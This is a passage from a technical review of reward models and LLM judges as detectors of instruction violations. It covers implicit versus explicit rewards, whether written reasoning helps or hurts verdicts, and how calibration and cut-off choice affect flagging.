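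The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities over the response's tokens, so how a training step on one response changes another's reward depends on which tokens they share. Shared tokens in similar contexts push the two rewards in the same direction, while different tokens at the same position can push them in opposite directions. For example, raising the reward of "Demand remained strong" can lower that of "Demand stayed strong", because making "remained" more likely takes probability from "stayed".

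Razin and colleagues proved that in the simplest case, with fixed vectors and one-token responses, an implicit model never does better than guessing on responses it hasn't seen in training. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

Real responses are longer than those in the one-step analysis, and real training also changes the vectors, so the paper reports experiments as well. In one, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data contained four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed, labelled as rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned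 to prefer the wrong paraphrase, which the one-step analysis predicts can happen.

The main experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from each, once on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, and once on mathematics. These are the average accuracies in ranking pairs:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
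|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap is largest in the fifth row, where the subject is the same but the solutions come from elsewhere, and the implicit models do barely better than guessing. In the third row, where the subject is new, the implicit models are instead ten points ahead. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to future work.

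The results on rewording probably matter more for detecting violations. A response can break a ban on mentioning prices in many ways, and a detector that relies on the particular words in its training data would miss a lot of them.

#### Where generative reward models fit

Implicit and generative rewards are easy to confuse because both come from token probabilities. An implicit reward uses the probability of the response itself, while a generative reward model takes the response as input and uses the probability of answering "Yes" to a question about it.

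Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to this second kind and found that it behaves like a model with a scalar head. The effect of a training step again depends mainly on the vectors. In their experiments, the generative models were more robust to rewording than the implicit ones. So whether a decoder's score comes from a new head or from the word "Yes" seems to matter little for robustness. But the analysis treats any written reasoning as part of the input, so it can't show whether the reasoning helps.

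### Better rankings, but not much better rewards

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a scalar model with a generative one that reasons before choosing between two responses. Both started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on the same set of about 40,500 human choices with written feedback. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because only the generative model was trained on the feedback, and it reads both responses together while the scalar model scores each alone.

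The generative model ranked responses much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks of response pairs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues then used each model as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy, and most of the advantage disappeared. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from GPT-4, the policy scored 27.4% before this training, 30.5% after training with the scalar reward and 31.4% with the generative one. When the reward models had 8 billion parameters, the policy scored 33.2% with the scalar reward and 35.8% with the generative one, but the scalar reward did slightly better on WildBench, another chat benchmark (49.8 to 48.3).

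The proposed cause is a mismatch between comparing and scoring. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and needs a number $r_i$ for every one. It reinforces a response in proportion to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. To get a number from the generative model, researchers usually take the probability that it names the response as better than a reference answer. Once the model has written its reasoning, however, the verdict is nearly settled, and the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related test with a judge that rated responses one at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

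Suppose four summaries, from best to worst, get rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02. Their advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the worst summary, but learns almost nothing about why the first is better than the third.

The remedy is to use the verdicts and ignore their probabilities. In one version, the generative model compares every response in the group with every other, and the reward is the number of wins times a constant $\alpha$:

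$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

The four summaries now win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If verdicts contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method looks for the order that overrules the fewest verdicts. Another version compares each response with eight "anchor" responses that a fixed model wrote in advance, so the standard doesn't shift as the policy improves.

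| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | Training time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 30.5% | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Generative, token probability | 31.4% | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Generative, wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Generative, wins against anchors, majority of 8 verdicts | 37.5% | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

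With the same number of queries, the probability-based reward from the 3-billion-parameter model reached at most 32.8%, so the gain doesn't come only from querying the judge more often.

The near-certain probabilities can't be the entire explanation either. A judge that skips the reasoning should be less certain, but rewards from such a judge led to similar scores, 32.4% and 35.1%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also didn't run a control that turned the scalar model's scores into win counts, which would have taken almost no extra effort. Without it, it's unclear whether ranking suits generative models in particular or would help with any reward.

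Win counts also work poorly for instruction following because they only compare the summaries with each other. The lowest-ranked of four summaries is penalised even if all four obey the instruction, and the best-written one is rewarded even if all four mention prices. A developer who wants the policy to stop mentioning prices needs a verdict on whether each response mentions them.

Other studies of training with generative judges disagree about whether it helps for the judge to reason before answering. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies trained with a trained 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961 when the judge gave only its answer and 803 when it reasoned first. When the judges had not been trained, the reasoning judge had the higher peak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges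 produced better policies, provided they had learned from the reasoning of a stronger judge and reasoned at enough length. A later section covers how policies can exploit such judges. In *SHE* (2025), a study of product search, the choice between a scalar and a generative reward hardly mattered. The final F1 was 77.3 with a scalar reward, 77.7 with a generative one and 77.0 with neither.

### Does the response satisfy this principle?

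*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a task very close to checking for violations. The model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", and decides whether the response satisfies the principle.

The principles come from human feedback in a public dataset, where annotators had written a paragraph or so about each response. A language model turned these comments into principles with yes/no verdicts and quoted the passage that supported each one. Nvidia dropped the 13.8% of principles that responses satisfied only partly, so the models weren't trained on such cases, which judges found hardest in MCJudgeBench. Nvidia also kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. When three people checked a sample, the majority agreed with the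 extracted verdict 88.9% of the time.

The scalar model starts from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and uses the yes/no score from the first section. The generative model starts from Qwen3-32B and computes the same score after writing out its reasoning. The table also includes an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which was trained on preferences between the same responses and doesn't receive a principle.

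| | Scalar, with principle | Generative, with principle | Bradley-Terry, no principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Under 0.1 s | Over 10 s | Under 0.1 s |
| RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.2% | 78.5% |
| JudgeBench | 76.3% | 81.4% | 68.9% |
| PrincipleBench, overall | 91.6% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| – Meets the prompt's requirements | 90.0% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| – Avoids repetition | 100% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
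| – Answers in the right language | 87.5% | 100% | 83.3% |

The reasoning model did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a response is correct. Its largest leads were on JudgeBench's reasoning questions (85.7% to 74.5%) and RM-Bench's mathematics (92.0% to 81.9%). PrincipleBench, built for this study, covers other qualities as well. In each of its 487 pairs, three annotators all agreed that one response satisfies a given principle and the other doesn't. A model passes if it gives the first response a higher score. The scalar model led on this benchmark by almost eight points, too large a gap to be chance.

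Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code leads reasoning models to focus on correctness and so give too little weight to qualities such as clarity. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because the scalar model was more than twice the size of the generative one, came from a different family and was trained differently.

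The row on the prompt's requirements is the most relevant to violations, because annotators marked responses that missed "one or more specific prompt requirement(s)". The published percentages imply 150 pairs in this category, so the scalar model got nine more right than the generative one, which could be luck. The Bradley-Terry model did as well as either without being given a principle. Naming the principle evidently didn't help here, perhaps because "meets the prompt's requirements" is so general. A principle such as "does not mention prices" would give the model much more specific guidance.

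PrincipleBench is also easier than detecting violations in one respect. A model could answer "Yes" for both responses in a pair and still pass, as long as it was more confident about the right one. A detector has to answer "No" when a response breaks the rule.

Instructions in IF-RewardBench have 5.4 constraints on average. Checking them one after another would take the scalar model about half a second and the generative model almost a minute.

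The two models also rate each response alone, so the order of the responses can't affect their scores, as it can when a judge compares two responses in writing. RewardAnything-8B, a generative model that makes such comparisons, picked the better response on JudgeBench 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

### When reasoning makes verdicts worse

A test on short stories is the clearest case of written reasoning doing harm. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as better. To make the labels more reliable, they required the winner to have clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, and balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them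 on 2,480 newer ones.

| Judge | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Scalar model (Bradley-Terry) | 78% |
| Generative model that writes only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge | 73% |
| Generative model that reasons first | 72% |

The scalar and generative models tied when neither had to write out its reasons, but requiring written reasons lowered the score by six points. Both versions without reasoning beat every prompted judge, even though the models had at most 12 billion parameters.

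Fein and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise to judgements of literary quality. They read 50 pairs of stories themselves and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many of the losers felt dry or confusing. Stories rarely lost because of grammatical mistakes. Since analyzing a joke doesn't make it funnier, it's hard to see what a judge could work out by reasoning step by step.

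Another possible explanation is that the reasoning model learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. It was trained on explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70% of the time as a prompted judge. If so, better explanations would do less harm. The reasoning version also improved with size, reaching 74%, while the version that wrote only a letter hardly changed.

The scalar model had learned something more general than what earns upvotes on one website. When it ranked new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, people preferred its top choice for a prompt to its bottom choice by 57% to 41%. Claude's choices did no better than chance in this test.

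### What reasoning could add in the worked example

A model judging the 47-word summary against its instruction has to find three constraints, count words, look for prices and assess the tone. Reasoning should help with some of these steps more than others.

A judge that writes can start with a checklist of the constraints. It can then count the words in each sentence, 15, 15 and 17, and add them up to 47. A scorer has to estimate the length in a single pass, without writing down a running total. It would probably get this case right because 47 is so far from 100, but a response of 101 words would be much harder. Going through the sentences one by one also makes the judge less likely to overlook the 40 euros in the last one.

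For formality, the judge can note that the summary has no slang or contractions, but a scorer that has read plenty of formal English can recognise the tone without spelling this out. Writing more also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes, such as deciding that "expects steady growth" sounds like advertising.

This fits Pan and colleagues' results, in which o3-mini beat GPT-4o on quantity limits but not on style and tone, though the two models differ in more than reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar pattern in individual cases. Reasoning helped judges when they had to verify something explicitly, made little difference when the answer was apparent on the surface, and made their judgements worse when it brought in irrelevant considerations.

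RLBFF fits less well with the idea that writing out a judgement helps when a judge can find the violation by going through the text. Repetition can be checked that way, yet the reasoning model got seven of the 39 pairs on repetition wrong and the scalar model got none wrong.

One reason may be that judges often fail to apply their own ability to solve the problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that generative reward models misjudged responses to between 14% and 37% of the problems they could solve. When the prompt contained the correct answer, the models judged about 95% of cases correctly. Sun and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve each problem before judging, rewarding it for both steps. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. For the summary, the equivalent would be a prompt that makes the judge write down the word count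 before judging the length.

Reasoning can also lead a reward model to misjudge which response follows the instruction. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the assistant should ask the user a question. One response asks it and the other only promises to ask questions, but faulty reasoning favoured the second. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by training on reasoning that led to the right verdict and to which the model itself had assigned a high probability. On RewardBench, the model trained on the selected reasoning scored 92.1, barely more than the 92.0 scored by the model that had produced the reasoning.

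It's not clear whether large or small judges gain more from reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved much more with size. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested the same models with and without reasoning as they judged responses about images by specific criteria, and the smaller models benefited more from reasoning. In IF-RewardBench, however, turning off reasoning hurt GLM-4.6 much more than the weaker Qwen-3-32B.

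A developer can use both formats. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative verdicts in a single model, and a checklist lets a developer choose a method for each constraint. In the worked example, a script would count the words and a scorer would judge the tone. The ban on prices could go to the scorer first, and to a reasoning judge only when the score is close to zero. That plan depends on whether a score near zero means that the scorer's verdict is uncertain.

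## Can the scores be read as probabilities?

The scores can be read as probabilities only after someone has checked them against labelled examples of the kind the detector will judge. Many models rank responses correctly but have no fixed score that separates "followed" from "violated", and written reasoning tends to push scores to the extremes. The best-calibrated models in recent tests learned to output probabilities directly. With those models, it is worthwhile to send doubtful cases to a stronger judge, as the last section proposed. Nobody seems to have measured calibration on single constraints, so the evidence comes from search, preference pairs and text classification.

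### Calibration and how researchers measure it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Of all the responses to which a calibrated detector gives a 70% chance of a violation, 70% contain one. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by probability, compare the average probability $p_b$ in each bin with the observed frequency $o_b$, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $n_b$ in the bin:

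$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - p_b \rvert$$

Suppose a detector scores 100 responses. It gives 20 of them a violation probability of 0.9, and 12 of those (60%) contain a violation. It gives the other 80 a probability of 0.1, and 8 of those (10%) contain one. The gaps between predicted and actual rates are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06. The ECE is small because 80 of the 100 responses have no gap, even though the detector's alarms are right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

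Because 20 of the 100 responses contain a violation, a detector that gave every response a probability of 0.2 would have an ECE of 0 but be useless. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. The first detector scores 0.138 and the useless one 0.160.

### Ranking well without a usable cut-off

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If you halve every violation probability, the order stays the same, but a cut-off at 0.5 no longer flags anything.

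Dinzinger and colleagues measured both properties when they compared rerankers. To measure calibration, they used the web searches, where people had labelled many irrelevant passages as well as relevant ones. In the table, F1 measures how well a cut-off picks out the relevant passages.

| Reranker | Type | Ranking, all ten collections | ECE | F1, cut-off at 0.5 | F1, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
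| Jev | Undisclosed | 59.1 | 0.075 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| The study's own reranker (9B) | Decoder | 59.4 | 0.111 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Prism-9B | Decoder | 59.0 | 0.242 | 50.7 | 54.7 |
| Set-Encoder-large | Encoder | 59.0 | 0.495 | 31.6 | 52.7 |
| Laya | Encoder | 43.5 | 0.127 | 37.5 | 38.5 |

Jev and Laya are decision models, which answer a question about a text by giving a probability for each option instead of generating text. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of them, in September 2026 and hasn't published its design. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes Laya as an encoder with 421 million parameters.

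Set-Encoder ranks passages as well as Prism-9B, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it keeps 52 of every 100 passages, which is far too many. Moving the cut-off corrects most of this. Laya's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, but it ranks passages hardly better than the keyword search that supplied them (43.2), so even the best cut-off gives a poor selection. Both models are encoders, yet Laya is among the better-calibrated models here and Set-Encoder is the worst, so architecture alone evidently doesn't determine calibration.

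The wording of the question also strongly affects calibration. Dinzinger and colleagues asked whether each passage answers the query. When they used a looser question that also accepted information that "directly addresses" the query, Jev's ECE tripled from 0.075 to 0.224, while its ranking hardly changed. A detector's calibration could shift in the same way if its question used "mentions prices" instead of "states a price".

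A test on legal text in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a checklist. Jev was given eight yes/no questions about each passage from online terms of service, one for each type of unfair clause. Averaged over the eight types, a passage with the clause scored higher than one without it 99.4% of the time. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5 the F1 was 0.499, because Jev's probabilities of "yes" were too high. Across this task and others with many rare labels, they averaged 0.209, while the true share of "yes" answers was 0.041. Cut-offs tuned on 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 to 0.748.

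Tuning the cut-off did not help on a harder task, finding void clauses in German consumer contracts, where the F1 stayed at 0.204. A void clause outscored a valid one only 78% of the time, so no cut-off could cleanly separate the two.

### Why pairwise training leaves the zero point open

For scalar reward models, the missing cut-off follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. As the first section noted, adding the same number to every reward leaves this loss unchanged. So does adding an amount $c(x)$ that is different for every prompt, because both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt and the amount cancels:

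$$-\log\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big) = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the worked example, the summary with the price got a reward of 0.7 and the corrected one got 1.2. Suppose another instruction asks for a haiku about rain, and a proper haiku gets −0.9 while a limerick gets −1.8. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off low enough to accept the haiku also accepts the summary with the price.

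The shifts between prompts may be modest in practice because one network scores all the prompts, but nothing in the loss limits them. They don't affect which of several responses to one prompt scores highest, but they matter when a developer rejects every response below a fixed score or compares failure rates between prompts.

The difference between two rewards gives only the probability that one response beats the other. That probability can be perfectly calibrated even when both summaries violate the instruction by mentioning prices.

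Dinzinger and colleagues point out that common ranking losses in search have the same freedom. For their own rerankers, they added a second loss that trains each passage's score towards "yes" or "no". Their 9-billion-parameter model ranks as well as Prism-9B, which starts from the same base model, and has less than half the calibration error. The training data also differed, so the added loss may not explain all of the improvement. A similar loss could anchor a reward model's scores, using responses that people or scripts have labelled as following or violating a constraint.

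### When violations are rare

Even a detector with known error rates gives alarms whose reliability depends on how common violations are. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are violations, $R$ the share of violations that the detector catches, and $F$ the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

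If a detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant cases, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common violations are. When 250 of 1,000 cases are violations, it catches 200 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the 750 compliant cases, so 73% of its 275 alarms are correct. When only 50 of the 1,000 are violations, it catches 40 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 compliant cases, so 30% of its 135 alarms are correct.

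About a quarter of the constraints in IF-RewardBench are violated. A policy that follows instructions well will violate fewer, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false as the policy improves.

Checklists add to the problem. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of followed constraints and its false alarms are independent, a response that follows all five of its constraints has a 41% chance ($1 - 0.9^5$) of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of followed constraints.

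### Reasoning pushes rerankers' scores to the extremes

The most careful work on how reasoning affects scores comes from reranking. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained two rerankers from each of three Qwen2.5 models, using the same roughly 386,000 examples. One answers "true" or "false" directly. The other first writes out its reasoning, which it learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both use the probability of "true" relative to "false" as the score. They also ran the reasoning rerankers with reasoning switched off, by pre-filling a short statement that the model had finished thinking.

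The table gives nDCG multiplied by 100. The web searches resemble the training data, and BRIGHT is a set of searches that are supposed to require reasoning.

| Reranker | Web, 1.5B | Web, 3B | Web, 7B | BRIGHT, 1.5B | BRIGHT, 3B | BRIGHT, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning | 55.9 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 15.6 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Reasoning switched off | 56.7 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 11.6 | 23.4 | 30.8 |

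The direct reranker outperformed the reasoning reranker at every size, even on BRIGHT, although reasoning helped on some BRIGHT subjects, such as competition mathematics. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning reranker also ranked better when it skipped the reasoning it had learned to do.

The scores suggest why. On one year of web searches, the direct 7-billion-parameter reranker put 11.4% of its scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning version put almost none in that range. It gave partly relevant passages high scores, so 29.0% of its scores were above 0.9, compared with 19.7% for the direct reranker. With its reasoning switched off, 21.4% of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

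In one example, the query is about how to treat a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compares jammed and broken fingers but mentions a splint. The model describes the passage as "somewhat relevant" in its reasoning, but it has only two possible answers and outputs "true", with a score of 0.999. The direct reranker gives the passage 0.374. A passage devoted to treating jammed fingers could hardly score higher than 0.999, so it can't rank clearly ahead of this one.

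Averaging the scores from eight samples of reasoning raised the reasoning reranker's results from 57.4 to 59.2 on web searches and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. Both were still below the results of the direct reranker, which writes no reasoning and needs only one pass.

#### Can training close the gap?

*Beyond Polarization* extends the comparison to seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and adds reasoning from a second teacher, Gemini 3 Pro. After fine-tuning, the direct version beat the better of the two reasoning versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, it led 73.7 to 70.1 on one year of web searches and 24.6 to 23.0 on BRIGHT. The gap remained with more training data and also appeared in a Llama model. Without fine-tuning, the results were less consistent, and some of the smaller models ranked better with reasoning.

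The study then tried three repairs on models with up to 14 billion parameters:

- Reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning reranker for correct yes/no answers. Its accuracy matched or beat the direct version's in eight of nine settings, but its ranking was still 0.3 to 3.7 points behind.
- Training on relevance grades from 0 to 4 gave both versions a finer target. Both improved, and on web searches the direct version stayed 2.0 to 11.3 points ahead.
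- A separate scorer read the finished reasoning along with the query and passage. It ranked 0.4 to 7.9 points below the direct version.

Another test shows that the loss occurs during reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to answer both before and after its reasoning. Even when the two answers were the same word, ranking by the probability of the first gave 72.7 on web searches, while ranking by the probability of the second gave 68.2.

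*Beyond Polarization* attributes the near-certain scores to the reasoning written before the answer. A direct scorer computes its answer from continuous vectors, which can hold fine differences between passages that a few sentences of reasoning only partly preserve. This can't be a strict limit, though, because the final token can still attend to the query and the passage. Training may be a simpler explanation. If the answer in the training examples nearly always agrees with the reasoning before it, the model learns to be almost certain of the answer once the reasoning has reached a conclusion. The probability then measures how clear the written conclusion is, even when that conclusion is wrong.

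### Would reasoning do the same to verdicts on violations?

Polarized scores may do little harm when a constraint is clear-cut. A ban on mentioning prices can't be partly broken in the way a passage can be partly relevant, so scoring every violation close to 0 loses nothing as long as the verdicts are right. The first repair in *Beyond Polarization* supports this, since yes/no accuracy recovered but the ranking didn't. Jedidi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used a cut-off of 0.5 to find highly relevant passages. Their direct 7-billion-parameter reranker had a higher F1 than the reasoning one in all five years of web searches, averaging 63.2 compared with 60.1. Their training didn't reward correct answers directly, so the two results are compatible.

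Constraints on tone or style do come in degrees, so for them the loss should resemble the one in reranking. Partly met constraints were the hardest for the judges in MCJudgeBench. The near-certain probabilities that made generative judges awkward as training rewards would also be a problem in detection, because a developer couldn't trade false alarms against misses. Lowering the cut-off on a direct scorer produces more alarms and catches more violations, but if nearly all of a judge's scores are below 0.01 or above 0.99, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 barely changes which responses it flags.

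Averaging over several samples restores some of the intermediate scores. If three of eight samples end in "No", the average is about 0.6, which at least marks the case as doubtful. Averaging doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

### Are generative judges overconfident?

Often, but much less on familiar benchmarks than on questions they can't answer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models with four generative judges on pairs of responses. These ECEs are for the probability that response A is better:

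| Judge | Type | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 0.019 |
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Generative | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 0.056 |
| Kev-4B | Decision model | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | Generative | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | Generative | 0.087 |
| Clef | Decision model | 0.132 |

The best decision models were better calibrated than every generative judge, and the worst was worse calibrated than all of them. Training seems to account for much of this difference. Kev-4B is a fine-tuned version of an open Qwen model, which had an ECE of 0.204 before fine-tuning.

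GPT-5.6 was better calibrated with reasoning than without it, which seems to contradict the reranking results. But the generative judges wrote their probability as a number, so they could still write "0.6" after reasoning, while the rerankers could only answer "true" or "false". The comparison is also rough because the results for the reasoning judges don't cover all the benchmarks.

The number a model writes as its score and the probability it assigns to a word are different signals, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other. Studies disagree about which is better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

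Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the wrong response, its confidence was at least 0.9 in 53% of cases on RewardBench and 68% on the harder JudgeBench. The shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 21% and 12% for Jev. These shares make GPT-6 look worse than it is, because only 3.5% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench, which is about what that level of confidence implies. Jev's rates were 2.1% and 6.5%.

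All the judges did little better than guessing when they had to spot made-up facts in general responses without a reference text. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 54% to 56% of 200 responses, where guessing gives 50%, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. A constraint such as "use only true statements" could also lead to high confidence and low accuracy.

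#### Natural language inference

On NLI, calibration seems to improve with accuracy. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev and two open decoders on ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset. They took the decoders' probabilities for the answer options directly, with no written reasoning. Jev was right 73.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.102, and Qwen3.8-27B was right 74.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.092. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B was right only 53.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.417, which would put its average confidence at about 96%. On AfriXNLI, which consists mostly of NLI in African languages, all three were less accurate, and the ECEs of Jev and Qwen rose to 0.165 and 0.142.

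None of the three is a known encoder, so we can't tell from these figures whether encoders, which lead in NLI accuracy, also give better-calibrated probabilities. The figures suggest that probabilities are least reliable on the hardest constraints. Across 22 multiple-choice datasets, Jev's ECE was highest where its accuracy was lowest, and Jev was overconfident on 20 of them.

### Using every probability the judge gives

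A judge that rates a response from 1 to 9 computes a probability for each rating, and most set-ups keep only the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) instead averages the ratings, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a judge gives one summary a 60% chance of a 7, 30% of an 8 and 10% of a 6, and another a 60% chance of a 7, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.2 and 6.0. The second average is lower because of the 30% chance of a 4, which may reflect a violation.

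The average was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons on RewardBench and MT-Bench. When the judges rated each response alone on RewardBench, without reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of pairs, and the average was higher for the right response in 69% of those pairs.

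Reasoning again narrowed the distribution. For GPT-4o's ratings of single responses on RewardBench, it reduced the average standard deviation, rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039. The judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons that used average ratings. These are older models, and the tests measured preferences, but anyone who can see a judge's token probabilities can do the same calculation.

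Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried lowering the average when a judge gave significant weight to low ratings. This raised Llama's result slightly, from 79.3% to 79.9%. The adjustment seems well suited to detecting violations, where a small chance of a serious failure matters more than a small chance of excellence.

### Choosing a cut-off and repairing the scores

With calibrated probabilities, the cut-off follows from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Flagging a response is worthwhile if the expected cost of missing a violation is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. For a violation probability $p$, that means $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, or

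$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.2. This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated. Otherwise, a developer has to find the cut-off on labelled examples. The two Ettin safety judges in an earlier section ranked responses about equally well but flagged very different shares of them, which shows how much the choice of cut-off matters.

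The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides every score $z$ by one number $T$ before the sigmoid:

$$p = \sigma(z/T)$$

Developers choose $T$ to fit labelled examples. A $T$ above 1 moves an overconfident model's probabilities closer to 0.5. The summary with the price had a yes/no score of −2, or a 12% probability of compliance, and with $T = 2$ that becomes 27%. The method never changes the order of the scores or moves a probability across 0.5, so it can't correct a bad ranking or a wrong verdict. It also can't remove a shift that differs from prompt to prompt, since every prompt gets the same $T$.

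The right $T$ also depends on the task. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for Jev on each of three benchmarks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. The first sharpens the probabilities and the other two soften them. On new examples from the same benchmarks, the fitted temperatures improved the probabilities for one benchmark but made them slightly worse for the other two, probably because the fitting samples were small.

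Platt scaling, $p = \sigma(az + b)$, adds an offset $b$, so it can move scores across 0.5. The offset reflects the share of positives in the examples used for fitting. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted the scaling on searches with about one relevant passage per query and applied it to searches with many more relevant passages per query. Prism-9B's F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 fell from 50.7 to 5.7 because almost every probability was too low.

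If a developer knows the new share of violations and the cases otherwise look the same as before, they can correct a probability by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. When violations go from one in four to one in twenty, the base odds go from 1/3 to 1/19, so the ratio is 3/19. A violation probability of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 12/19, a probability of 0.39, so a case with that score is now more likely to be a false alarm than a violation.

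#### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

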